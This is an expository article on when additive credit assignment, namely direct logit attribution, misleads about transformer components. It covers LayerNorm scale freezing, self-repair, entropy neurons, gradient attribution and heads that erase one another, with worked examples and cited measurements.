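# Additive credit assignment to transformer components: when it misleads

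## How a transformer's output is split into component contributions

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies current large language models. Given a piece of text, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside such networks, often want to know which internal parts produced a particular score. They commonly write the score as a sum with one term per part and treat the parts with the largest terms as the causes. This set of terms is called an additive attribution. Computing it takes little compute, since a single run of the model supplies every term. The method suits transformers because much of their computation is addition, but the non-additive steps cause difficulties.

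### The residual stream and the final readout

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. Researchers call the vector being updated at each position the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers.

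The sum can go finer than layers. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. Code usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same answer as a sum of separate head outputs. An MLP block's output is likewise a sum over its neurons, each neuron's activation times a fixed vector, plus a constant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole attention layer down to one neuron, and they count the embedding too. If $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last token position, the final residual stream there is

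$$r = \sum_i c_i .$$

The split is exact at any level of detail, as long as the list of components covers everything and counts nothing twice. Listing both an attention head and the layer that contains it, for example, would count the head twice.

The model normalises $r$ and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the softmax exponentiates, the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. Without the normalisation step, each logit would be a sum of dot products, one per component.

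The older form of that step is LayerNorm, from *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ in training. (Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root.) Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed dropping the mean and the bias:

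$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performs comparably to LayerNorm with 7% to 64% less running time, and model families such as Llama use RMSNorm. Apart from LayerNorm's bias, the two methods give the same output whenever the entries of $x$ average to zero.

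Most of LayerNorm is harmless for attribution. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map that removes one direction from the vector. The gain multiplies into the columns of $W_U$, and the bias becomes a constant added to each logit. Folding all of this into the neighbouring weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The division by $\sigma$ cannot be folded in, because $\sigma$ depends on the vector it divides and no fixed matrix can reproduce that. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with batch normalisation, an older method that can be folded entirely into the weights because its statistics are constant after training.

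What remains after folding is one number per position, the LayerNorm scale, written $S$ here for either kind of normalisation. With $w_y$ for token $y$'s row of the folded unembedding (its output direction) and $b_y$ for the constant,

$$\mathrm{logit}_y = \frac{w_y\cdot r}{S} + b_y .$$

Every component's term gets the same divisor, and nearly every component has some part in determining what that divisor is.

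### Direct logit attribution

Putting the sum for $r$ into this formula gives

$$\mathrm{logit}_y - b_y = \sum_i \frac{w_y\cdot c_i}{S},$$

and direct logit attribution reports the $i$-th term as component $i$'s score. The procedure is short. One runs the model on a prompt and saves every component's output at the last position, along with $S$. One then picks a token, or more often a correct token and a rival, in which case the relevant direction is the difference $w_y - w_{y'}$. The score is the dot product of the component's output with that direction, divided by the saved $S$. The divisor has to come from the full residual stream: normalising each head's output by its own size would destroy the sum. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, are explicit about this. They fix the scale at its value from the forward pass, and the logits then become linear in the layer outputs.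 This is a frozen scale. A live scale is one that the model recomputes when a component changes.

The formula is an identity at the observed $S$, and researchers use it to check their code. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how models pick up invented labels from examples in a prompt, compared the sum of component terms with the model's own logit difference on every prompt. The mean error was 0.045 nats (natural-log units, the units of logits) in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the scores add up to 0.04 more than the true difference of 4.31 logits. Gaps this small look like numerical error, though neither paper gives a cause. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls the method a "fixed-scale approximation". That name is fair only when someone uses one term to predict the effect of changing its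 component, because $S$ would change too.

The method goes back to a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens". The lens applies GPT-2's output map to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there. Across the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2, the top tokens went from near-nonsense to shallow guesses to the final answer. In the post, nostalgebraist warned that the lens gives access to "some of what is going on, not all of it".

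The logit lens decodes the residual stream, a running total of component outputs. Elhage and colleagues analyzed the individual outputs instead, arguing that the residual stream is not the fundamental object because it is only the sum of what many heads and neurons have written. In small attention-only models with at most two layers, they computed a "logit effect" for each head by multiplying its output directly by the unembedding matrix. Their main equations ignore LayerNorm, which they address in an appendix. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents this method, direct logit attribution, as an extension of the logit lens. It also splits each head's score by source token, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to.

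Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied this style of analysis to a natural-language behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In their task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model finishes a sentence in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but this percentage ignores every other token in the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of many later papers to use the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small.

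The IOI study found its "name mover" heads through interventions, although it is sometimes remembered as a triumph of direct logit attribution. Wang and colleagues first swapped in activations from other sentences to locate the heads whose output mattered to the logits. To learn what these heads were doing, they then took the dot product of each head's output with a name's unembedding vector. The more a head attended to a name, the larger this dot product was (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that the dot products skip the final LayerNorm and so lack the proper scaling. They also tried approximations that included LayerNorm, but found them complicated and got similar plots.

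### Changing a component

Direct logit attribution describes one run of the model. Making a causal claim requires comparing that run with another in which something is different, and researchers do this in several ways.

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that does not depend on the current input, and measures the change in the model's output. The replacement may be zero or the component's average output over many prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so that a head's averaged output could still indicate that a name was needed, but not which one.

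Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three forward passes. The first pass runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves an activation. The second runs "The Colosseum is in" unchanged. The third runs the Colosseum prompt again with the saved activation in place, to test whether the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a positive result concerns only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching will not detect a component that handles any of those shared facts.

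The total effect of such a change is the difference in output when all later components recompute in response. The direct effect is the difference when the later components keep the outputs they had in the original run. McGrath and colleagues write these in the notation of causal inference, where $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ marks a value set by hand. For an output $Y$, a component that goes from $c_i$ to $c_i'$, and later components $M$ with original values $m$,

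$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(\mathrm{do}(c_i = c_i')) - Y, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = Y(\mathrm{do}(c_i = c_i',\, M = m)) - Y .$$

*Direct logit attribution*, a short note by Wendler (2024), gives the intuition, leaving out normalisation. If $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ is what the subsequent computation adds, the logits are the sum of a direct term, $W_U a$, and an indirect term, $W_U R(a)$. The indirect term includes everything the later layers would have written anyway, so setting $a$ to zero changes it by $W_U(R(0) - R(a))$ rather than removing it. Computing this change takes another run.

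Direct logit attribution is closely related to the direct effect. If a component's output is set to zero while the later components and $S$ are held fixed, the logit changes by exactly minus the component's score, as the derivation in McGrath and colleagues implies. But papers differ in what they hold fixed when measuring a "direct" effect. Baroni and colleagues let the final LayerNorm recompute its scale and define the direct effect of $c$ as $\mathrm{LN}(r)W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)W_U$, which direct logit attribution only estimates. In the IOI study, direct paths run through later MLP blocks but not through other heads. Rushing and Nanda use "direct effect" for the projection itself. None of these conventions is wrong, but readers can misinterpret a result if they assume a different convention from the one used to compute it.

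Direct and total effects can differ greatly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that replacing the sentence Qwen3-4B had to label with one from the other class moved the logit difference by −1.33 nats. Patching in only the attention outputs of layers 21–29 from the altered prompt reproduced −1.10 of that. Direct logit attribution assigned −0.36 to attention in those layers and −1.12 to attention in layers 30–35. The paper explains that heads in the earlier band collect the label information and heads in the last six layers copy it into the logits. Layers 21–29 thus account for more than four fifths of the effect when measured by total effect, and layers 30–35 do when measured by direct score, so the two figures cannot both be shares of a single total.

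### Two vectors and a division

An example isolates the part of the problem caused by normalisation. Let the residual stream be the sum of two component outputs, $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, and the logit is the second coordinate of the result. The stream is $(3, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the logit is $4/5 = 0.8$. With the scale frozen at 5, the score of $a$ is $0/5 = 0$ and the score of $b$ is $4/5 = 0.8$. These scores necessarily add up to the logit.

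The example drops centring, the learned gain and a constant factor. Zhang and Sennrich note that the root mean square differs from the length only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so real RMSNorm would multiply every logit and score here by $\sqrt{2}$ without changing their ratios. Centring would make a two-dimensional example useless, because LayerNorm without gain and bias sends every vector whose second coordinate is larger to the same point, $(-1, 1)$. The example also has no later layers, so the division is the only step between the two components and the logit.

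The statement "$b$ contributed 0.8" would have little ambiguity if the model were linear from end to end and the comparison value were zero. This may be why it sounds clearer than it is.

The value 0.8 may be a record of what $b$ wrote in one run, with no implication for other runs. As a record, it is correct, because $b$'s output, projected onto the output direction and divided by the scale in that run, is 0.8.

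The score of $b$ may be read as a claim about how the logit would change without $b$. Testing that claim requires choosing what to put in $b$'s place and whether to recompute the scale from the new vector's length (a live scale) or keep it fixed (a frozen scale). If $b$ is replaced with zero, the logit falls from 0.8 to 0 under either scale, so the score matches the change in the logit. This is not true of $a$ under a live scale, because $a$ has a score of 0 but removing it shortens the vector and changes the logit.

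The 0.8 could instead be interpreted as $b$'s fair share of the total. When the separate effects of components don't add up to their joint effect, assigning shares requires a rule for dividing the difference, such as Shapley values or integrated gradients. The frozen-scale split gives everything to $b$, but $a$ supplies part of the length by which the model divides $b$'s 4. Whether $a$ should therefore get a negative share depends on the rule and can't be settled by running the model again.

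## Freezing the LayerNorm scale

In the two-vector example, $a$ scores 0 because it affects the logit only through the scale. A short calculation gives the size of the effect that freezing omits, and several groups have measured this effect in real models.

### What a frozen scale leaves out

Suppose an intervention changes one component's output by $\Delta c$, and nothing downstream responds except the final normalisation, whose scale goes from $S$ to $S'$. Leaving aside the constant $b_y$, which the scale does not touch, the logit goes from $w\cdot r/S$ to $w\cdot(r+\Delta c)/S'$. Rushing and Nanda rearrange the difference into two terms:

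$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}, \qquad \Delta\mathrm{DE} = \frac{w\cdot\Delta c}{S}.$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the component's frozen score. A frozen-scale calculation predicts only this change. The first term rescales the model's original logit. It can be large even when $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is zero, because it grows with the full logit rather than with the component's contribution.

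Adding the old logit to both sides gives a simpler form:

$$\mathrm{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\mathrm{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}).$$

The bracket is the logit that the frozen calculation predicts, and the live result is that prediction times $S/S'$. The two agree only if the scale stays the same or the predicted logit is zero.

Removing $a$ from the example shortens the stream from 5 to 4. The frozen calculation leaves the logit at 0.8, and multiplying by $5/4$ gives the true value of 1. The direct effect of $a$, defined as the logit with $a$ minus the logit without it, is therefore −0.2. Removing $b$ shortens the stream even more, from 5 to 3, but the frozen prediction is then zero, so rescaling doesn't change it. The score of $b$ matches its removal effect only because $b$ supplies the entire logit.

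By the formula, removing a component lowers a positive logit exactly when the component's share of the logit exceeds the fraction by which its removal shrinks the scale. Component $a$ supplies 0% of the logit and its removal shrinks the scale by 20%, while for $b$ the figures are 100% and 40%. If a head supplies 3% of a positive logit and its removal shrinks the scale by 5%, its frozen score is positive, but removing it raises the logit.

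The final scale divides every logit by the same number, so (again leaving aside the constants) freezing it changes the margin between two tokens after an ablation but never which one ranks higher. Rushing and Nanda work out the case of $S/S' = 1.02$, which adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 logits. That is a fair amount, since in many models a head's direct effect already counts as significant above 1. For the average IOI gap of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, the same ratio would add only 0.07.

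The ranking guarantee covers only the final normalisation. GPT-2 also normalises the input to every attention and MLP block. A changed scale there passes through the attention softmax or the MLP's activation function, so its effect on the output can favour one token over another.

### Self-repair from the scale alone

Rushing and Nanda found this term while studying self-repair, the tendency of the rest of a model to make up for an ablated component. They define it as

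$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. When a head with a positive direct effect has negative self-repair, this is called breakage, because the ablation makes later components do worse.

They mostly used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. The replacement output rarely promotes the correct token, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is usually close to minus the original direct effect. The text came from The Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia family of open models. They ran a million tokens through the Pythia models and through GPT-2 Small and Medium, and fewer through larger models such as Llama-7B. Each head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they often averaged over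 just the 2% of tokens where that effect was highest.

Many heads showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia models run the attention and MLP blocks of a layer in parallel, so no component writes to the residual stream after a last-layer head. Only the final LayerNorm scale can account for self-repair of these heads.

To test how the LayerNorm scale responds to ablation, Rushing and Nanda compared $S$ with $S'$ for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using that head's top 2% of tokens. The scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

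Some geometry accounts for this. Let $q$ be the sum of all the other components' outputs (centred, in the case of LayerNorm). The squared length of the stream is

$$|q+c|^2 = |q|^2 + 2\,q\cdot c + |c|^2 .$$

Setting $c$ to zero deletes the last two terms, which shortens the stream unless $c$ points sufficiently against $q$. Even an output at right angles to everything else adds length, as $a$ does in the example. Resampling replaces those two terms with the corresponding terms for the new output, so the stream shortens only if the original output added more length than the new one. Rushing and Nanda argue that it usually does on the tokens they selected, because where one head strongly promotes the right answer, other components probably promote it too, and their outputs line up.

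The percentages depend on which head and tokens were selected. They chose the head because it "demonstrates this phenomena well", and they say that picking tokens with a high direct effect exaggerates the fall in scale. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, all three ablations moved the scale by similar amounts, while for another, zero ablation moved it much more than the other two did. In Pythia-160M, they found a last-layer head for which zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. No later components could have caused the rise, so the head must have been contributing a larger share of the scale than of the logit.

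Their best-known estimate is that the final scale makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers of most models. They subtracted the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers from each head's self-repair, and assigned the remainder to the scale. For each token, they divided this remainder by the head's original direct effect and capped the result between 0% and 100%. They then averaged the results.

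The average depends heavily on capping the ratios between 0% and 100%. Without the caps, the ratios were too extreme to interpret, because some were divided by direct effects near zero. Raising negative ratios to 0% pushes the average up by ignoring how much the changed scale worsened the loss on those tokens, while cutting large ratios to 100% pushes it down. Rushing and Nanda concede that the 30% figure could partly mean that the scale effect exceeds the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists and is not small. Their introduction also gives the 30% as a share of self-repair, but this calculation supports it only as a share of the direct effect.

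*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a more controlled test, though in a single small model. When the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small are ablated, some later heads, called backup heads, partly compensate. The experiment replayed the mean and denominator of every LayerNorm from an intact run while the name movers were ablated. With these values frozen, the backup heads kept 0.81 of their normal growth (0.062 against 0.076), so most of the compensation, though not all, survives without any change of scale.

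Freezing also made the backups easier to distinguish from other heads. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, and a score for how well the method separates the two groups (1 would be perfect) rose from 0.941 to 0.983. A shrinking scale may have slightly inflated every head's apparent contribution, which would blur the difference. The 0.81 is not directly comparable to the 30%, because it concerns particular heads on one task and involves all of the model's LayerNorms instead of only the last.

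Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was deliberate. The part of it that comes from the LayerNorm scale now seems to them to be a mathematical side effect of giving the residual stream an unusual length. They suggest limiting this effect by avoiding zero ablation or by freezing LayerNorm during the ablation.

### The size of the error in GPT-2 Small

Self-repair mixes the scale with everything else that happens after an ablation. Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen score with the live direct effect and nothing else. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they computed both quantities for the token that actually came next. Their measure of error is

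$$\mathrm{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{DE}_i|}\times 100\%,$$

where DLA is the direct logit attribution score. In the two-vector example the errors are 0.2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and the true effects have sizes 0.2 and 0.8, so the measure gives 20%. For GPT-2 Small it gave 49.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. The typical error was about half as large as the typical effect.

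They then built a version of GPT-2 Small in which the frozen score has to be exact. They replaced the standard deviation in one LayerNorm at a time with a fixed number, its average over tokens, and kept training the model so that it could adapt before the next replacement. The whole process took 300 training steps. The error in the finished model was 0.00%, because with a constant divisor the two quantities are the same expression. A control copy trained for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms in place had an error of 57.85%, so the extra training does not explain the improvement.

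Removing the normalisation raised validation loss by 0.067 nats against that control in GPT-2 Small, and by 0.025 nats in the much larger GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these particular models perform comparably without it at inference. The narrower claim is safer because GPT-2 XL is the largest model they converted. A converted model gives exact scores, but it is a slightly different model, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in treating it as a stand-in for the original.

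The 49% error depends on the choice to measure a head's "true" effect by setting its output to zero. In Rushing and Nanda's test, zero ablation shrank the scale more often than the other kinds of ablation did, so replacing the output with its average might well give a smaller error.

The 49% error is also for single logits, whereas most circuit studies use the difference between two. The error might be larger or smaller for logit differences. Adding the same amount to every token's logit does not change the model's probabilities, but the first term in the ablation formula multiplies the logit and so grows with that amount. Rushing and Nanda centre the logits at zero for this reason, and the shared amount cancels in a difference between two tokens. The figure is also an average over all heads, so it does not show whether the errors fall on the few heads that a circuit study would pick out.

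### Neurons that act through the scale

Trained models contain neurons much like component $a$, which writes only in a direction that the logit ignores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group in the last MLP layer called entropy neurons, or confidence neurons. These have unusually large output weights but barely move any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably does something useful.

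GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the singular values of the unembedding matrix give the factor by which it stretches each of 768 perpendicular directions. From about the 755th onwards, these factors drop to nearly zero. Anything written in the last dozen or so directions has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it still adds to the length of the residual stream vector. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions.

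Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the added length explains the neurons' effect. They set a neuron's activation to its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the absolute change in the model's loss, once with the final LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases freezing the scale left only a small fraction of the effect. Since these neurons are in the last layer, no later component could have produced the difference.

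Under mean ablation, freezing the scale made little difference for the random neurons, which represent typical last-layer neurons. This is a much smaller effect than the 49% Baroni and colleagues found, but they zero-ablated heads and measured a single logit, while the neuron study measured loss. Neither study supports assuming the same size of error for all components.

An active entropy neuron lengthens the stream and shrinks all the logits together, which spreads the probability over more tokens without much affecting which one ranks first. In the example, $a$ likewise lowers the logit from 1 to 0.8. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. In one text, GPT-2 Small gave a high probability to "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes", but the text continued differently. The entropy neuron they were studying was active there and reduced the loss. When the model's prediction was right, the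 same neuron slightly increased the loss.

The neuron's effect is especially large when a text repeats itself, since a model can then predict the next token by copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When they kept the neuron's activity from rising above its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%, so the model was more certain without the neuron's extra activity.

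In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing any of the top three entropy neurons with its average changed the loss, but in Baroni and colleagues' version without LayerNorm, the same replacement didn't change it. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 against 2.86 in the original, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the neurons' effect is only part of the reason.

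Direct logit attribution gives an entropy neuron a score near zero. That score is roughly right for explaining why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", but wrong for explaining why it gave "Mary" 70% rather than 95%. Stolfo and colleagues point out that standard attribution would have missed these neurons altogether, and a reader can't tell from a list of top-scoring components that any are missing.

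### Why researchers freeze the scale anyway

Freezing the LayerNorm scale is convenient because it makes scores add up, but the stronger reason to do it comes from gradients. A common way to score a component is gradient times input, which multiplies the component's output by the gradient of the logit with respect to that output. In a linear model with no constant term, these scores sum to the model's output, but they cannot do so if the scale is not frozen.

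If every component's output doubles, so does the residual stream, and so does $S$. The logit stays the same. A function that does not change when its whole input is rescaled has no slope in that direction, so the scores must sum to zero. Differentiating $w\cdot r/S$, with $S$ proportional to the length of $r$, gives the score of component $i$:

$$c_i\cdot\nabla\,\mathrm{logit} = \frac{w\cdot c_i}{S} - \mathrm{logit}\times\frac{r\cdot c_i}{|r|^2}.$$

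The first term is the frozen score. The second subtracts the logit multiplied by the component's share of the squared length. Because those shares add up to 1, the subtracted amounts cancel the entire logit when summed over components. In the example, $a$ has $9/25$ of the squared length and gets $0 - 0.8\times 9/25 = -0.288$. Component $b$ has $16/25$ and gets $0.8 - 0.8\times 16/25 = +0.288$.

| Score in the example (logit 0.8) | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
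|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Removal to zero, live scale | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times input, live scale | −0.288 | +0.288 | 0 |

The scores in the last row are correct as sensitivities. Making $a$ 1% larger lowers the logit by about 0.0029, making $b$ 1% larger raises it by the same amount, and enlarging both by 1% has no effect. The scores don't work as shares of the logit of 0.8, because they would sum to zero whatever the logit was. Freezing the scale before taking the gradient removes the second term and leaves exactly the direct logit attribution scores, which again sum to the logit.

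Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for a LayerNorm anywhere in a network. The sum does not quite vanish, because of the tiny constant under the root, written $\epsilon$ here. The total credit that gradient times input passes back through the layer is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j),$$

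where $R(y_j)$ is the credit arriving at the layer's outputs and $R(x_i)$ the credit reaching its inputs. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 gets through. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse. Their remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant during the gradient computation, which takes one extra call in the code and leaves the model's output as it was.

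They also tested whether the frozen version gives high scores to the inputs that matter. In the text tasks, they started from a sentence made entirely of "unknown" tokens and restored the real words in order of score, tracking the probability of the correct class. Better scores should raise that probability sooner. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the area under this curve was 0.847 with ordinary gradient times input and 0.907 with the LayerNorm scales frozen. Freezing the attention weights instead gave 0.855, and freezing both gave 0.908. Freezing the scales alone increased the area on all nine datasets, which included molecules and images of digits, though only from 0.942 to 0.947 for the digits. Freezing also gave better results on all nine in a second test, where they removed the least relevant inputs first.

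This is good evidence that freezing the scale ranks inputs more usefully. It does not show that any individual score equals a causal effect, because adding inputs in ranked order mainly tests the ranking. The models were also classifiers, and the scores were for their inputs rather than for heads or neurons. Researchers also freeze the scales when they draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features affect one another.

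The evidence is less clear for attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation to activation patching. It multiplies the difference between a component's outputs on two prompts by the gradient, which estimates the effect of every possible patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the method's errors, because a scale that isn't frozen flattens the gradient in the direction of the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 IOI prompts by patching the residual stream before each layer, where the method is known to be inaccurate. Attribution patching did no better on the model without LayerNorm than on the control, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). They conclude that the errors probably come from other non-linear parts of the network.

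However, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) greatly improved the shortcut on the same task with a method that includes freezing. The method replaces the ordinary gradient with one that treats several quantities as constants, including the normalisation scale and the multiplying factor inside each activation function. In models whose MLPs multiply two signals together, it also halves the credit at that multiplication. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlated each method's estimates with the results of real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The models they tested included Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which use RMSNorm.

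| Correlation with activation patching: ordinary gradient → RelP | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (LayerNorm) | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.195 → 0.992 |
| Qwen2-0.5B (RMSNorm) | 0.684 → 0.922 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.717 → 0.981 |
| Gemma2-2B (RMSNorm) | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B (RMSNorm) | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

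Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied these rules together in every model, so their results cannot show how much of the gain comes from freezing the scale. Baroni and colleagues' null result suggests that, in GPT-2 Small at least, the treatment of the activation functions may account for much of it. The comparison is loose, since Baroni and colleagues measured absolute errors in a retrained model, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured correlations in the original.

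The RMSNorm results show that the problem is not limited to LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda note that their scale effect works the same way under RMSNorm, and Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Gemma 2B and in LLaMA2 7B, which has no LayerNorm. But neither the neuron study nor RelP measures the frozen score's error for each head in these larger models, so there is no figure to compare with the 49%. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the RelP tests, even the improved estimates correlated with real patching at only 0.55 to 0.62. RelP leaves the gradient through attention unchanged, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest looking there for further gains.

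## Components that erase or compensate for one another

Freezing the scale removes one way in which components affect one another's terms. Others remain, because later components read what earlier ones wrote and adjust their own output to it. McGrath and colleagues describe two such cases with one equation. A component writes a value $x$, which is normally $u$, and later components add $f(x,u)$, so the output is $y = x + f(x,u)$. The two cases are

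$$f = -x \;\;\text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \;\;\text{(self-repair)}.$$

Under erasure, the output is always 0. Under self-repair, it is $u$ even if $x$ is set to zero. Removing the component therefore doesn't change the output in either case, but if $y$ is a logit, the component's direct score is $u$ in both. Real models show both patterns, usually partially.

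### Writing and then erasing

To add erasure to the two-vector example, suppose an early component writes $(0, 10)$ and a later one reads this and writes $(0, -10)$. The stream still ends at $(3, 4)$, with a length of 5 and a logit of 0.8. The new components score +2 and −2, so both rank above $b$ by size. The scores still sum exactly to the logit. But if the early component were removed, the later one would have nothing to cancel, and the logit would stay at 0.8.

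There is a plausible reason for a network to do this. Elhage and colleagues noted that a transformer's neurons and heads have far more dimensions between them than the residual stream does, and speculated that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio

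$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|b|^2},$$

which is 1 when $a$ contains all of $b$, 0 when it contains none, and negative when $a$ points against $b$.

They tracked every component's output through the layers on 300 samples of the model's training text. L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero) stood out. Its ratio was about 1 once it had written, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads consistently wrote output that opposed L0H2's, and together they removed 90.7% of it in the median case.

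Opposite vectors could be a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues also tested for a causal link. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute what they copy, and changed nothing else. Most of the erasure disappeared, and the ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91.

Direct logit attribution scores the writer and the erasers separately. Janiak and colleagues scored both on the difference between the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 text samples. For the erasers, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70. For every logit that L0H2 seemed to contribute, the erasers removed about 0.61 on average, less than the 90.7% measured on the vectors themselves.

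Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which the score would mislead. They picked four tokens whose output directions line up with what L0H2 writes ("bottom", "State", "Church" and Python's double underscore) and wrote a prompt for each that made it the natural continuation. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and L0H2 has a substantial score in favour of "bottom". That score does not depend on the word "top" being in the prompt. When they gave L0H2 unrelated text as its input, its score stayed the same on all four prompts, whereas the same swap drastically changed the scores of other high-scoring heads.

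The swap shows that L0H2's score does not depend on the prompt. This alone doesn't show that the head has no effect, since a head that always pushed towards "bottom" would give the same result. The erasure is the evidence that the push has little effect. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push cancels out, and checking the scores with activation patching. Their evidence concerns one head in one small model, and they chose the four tokens to make the method fail.

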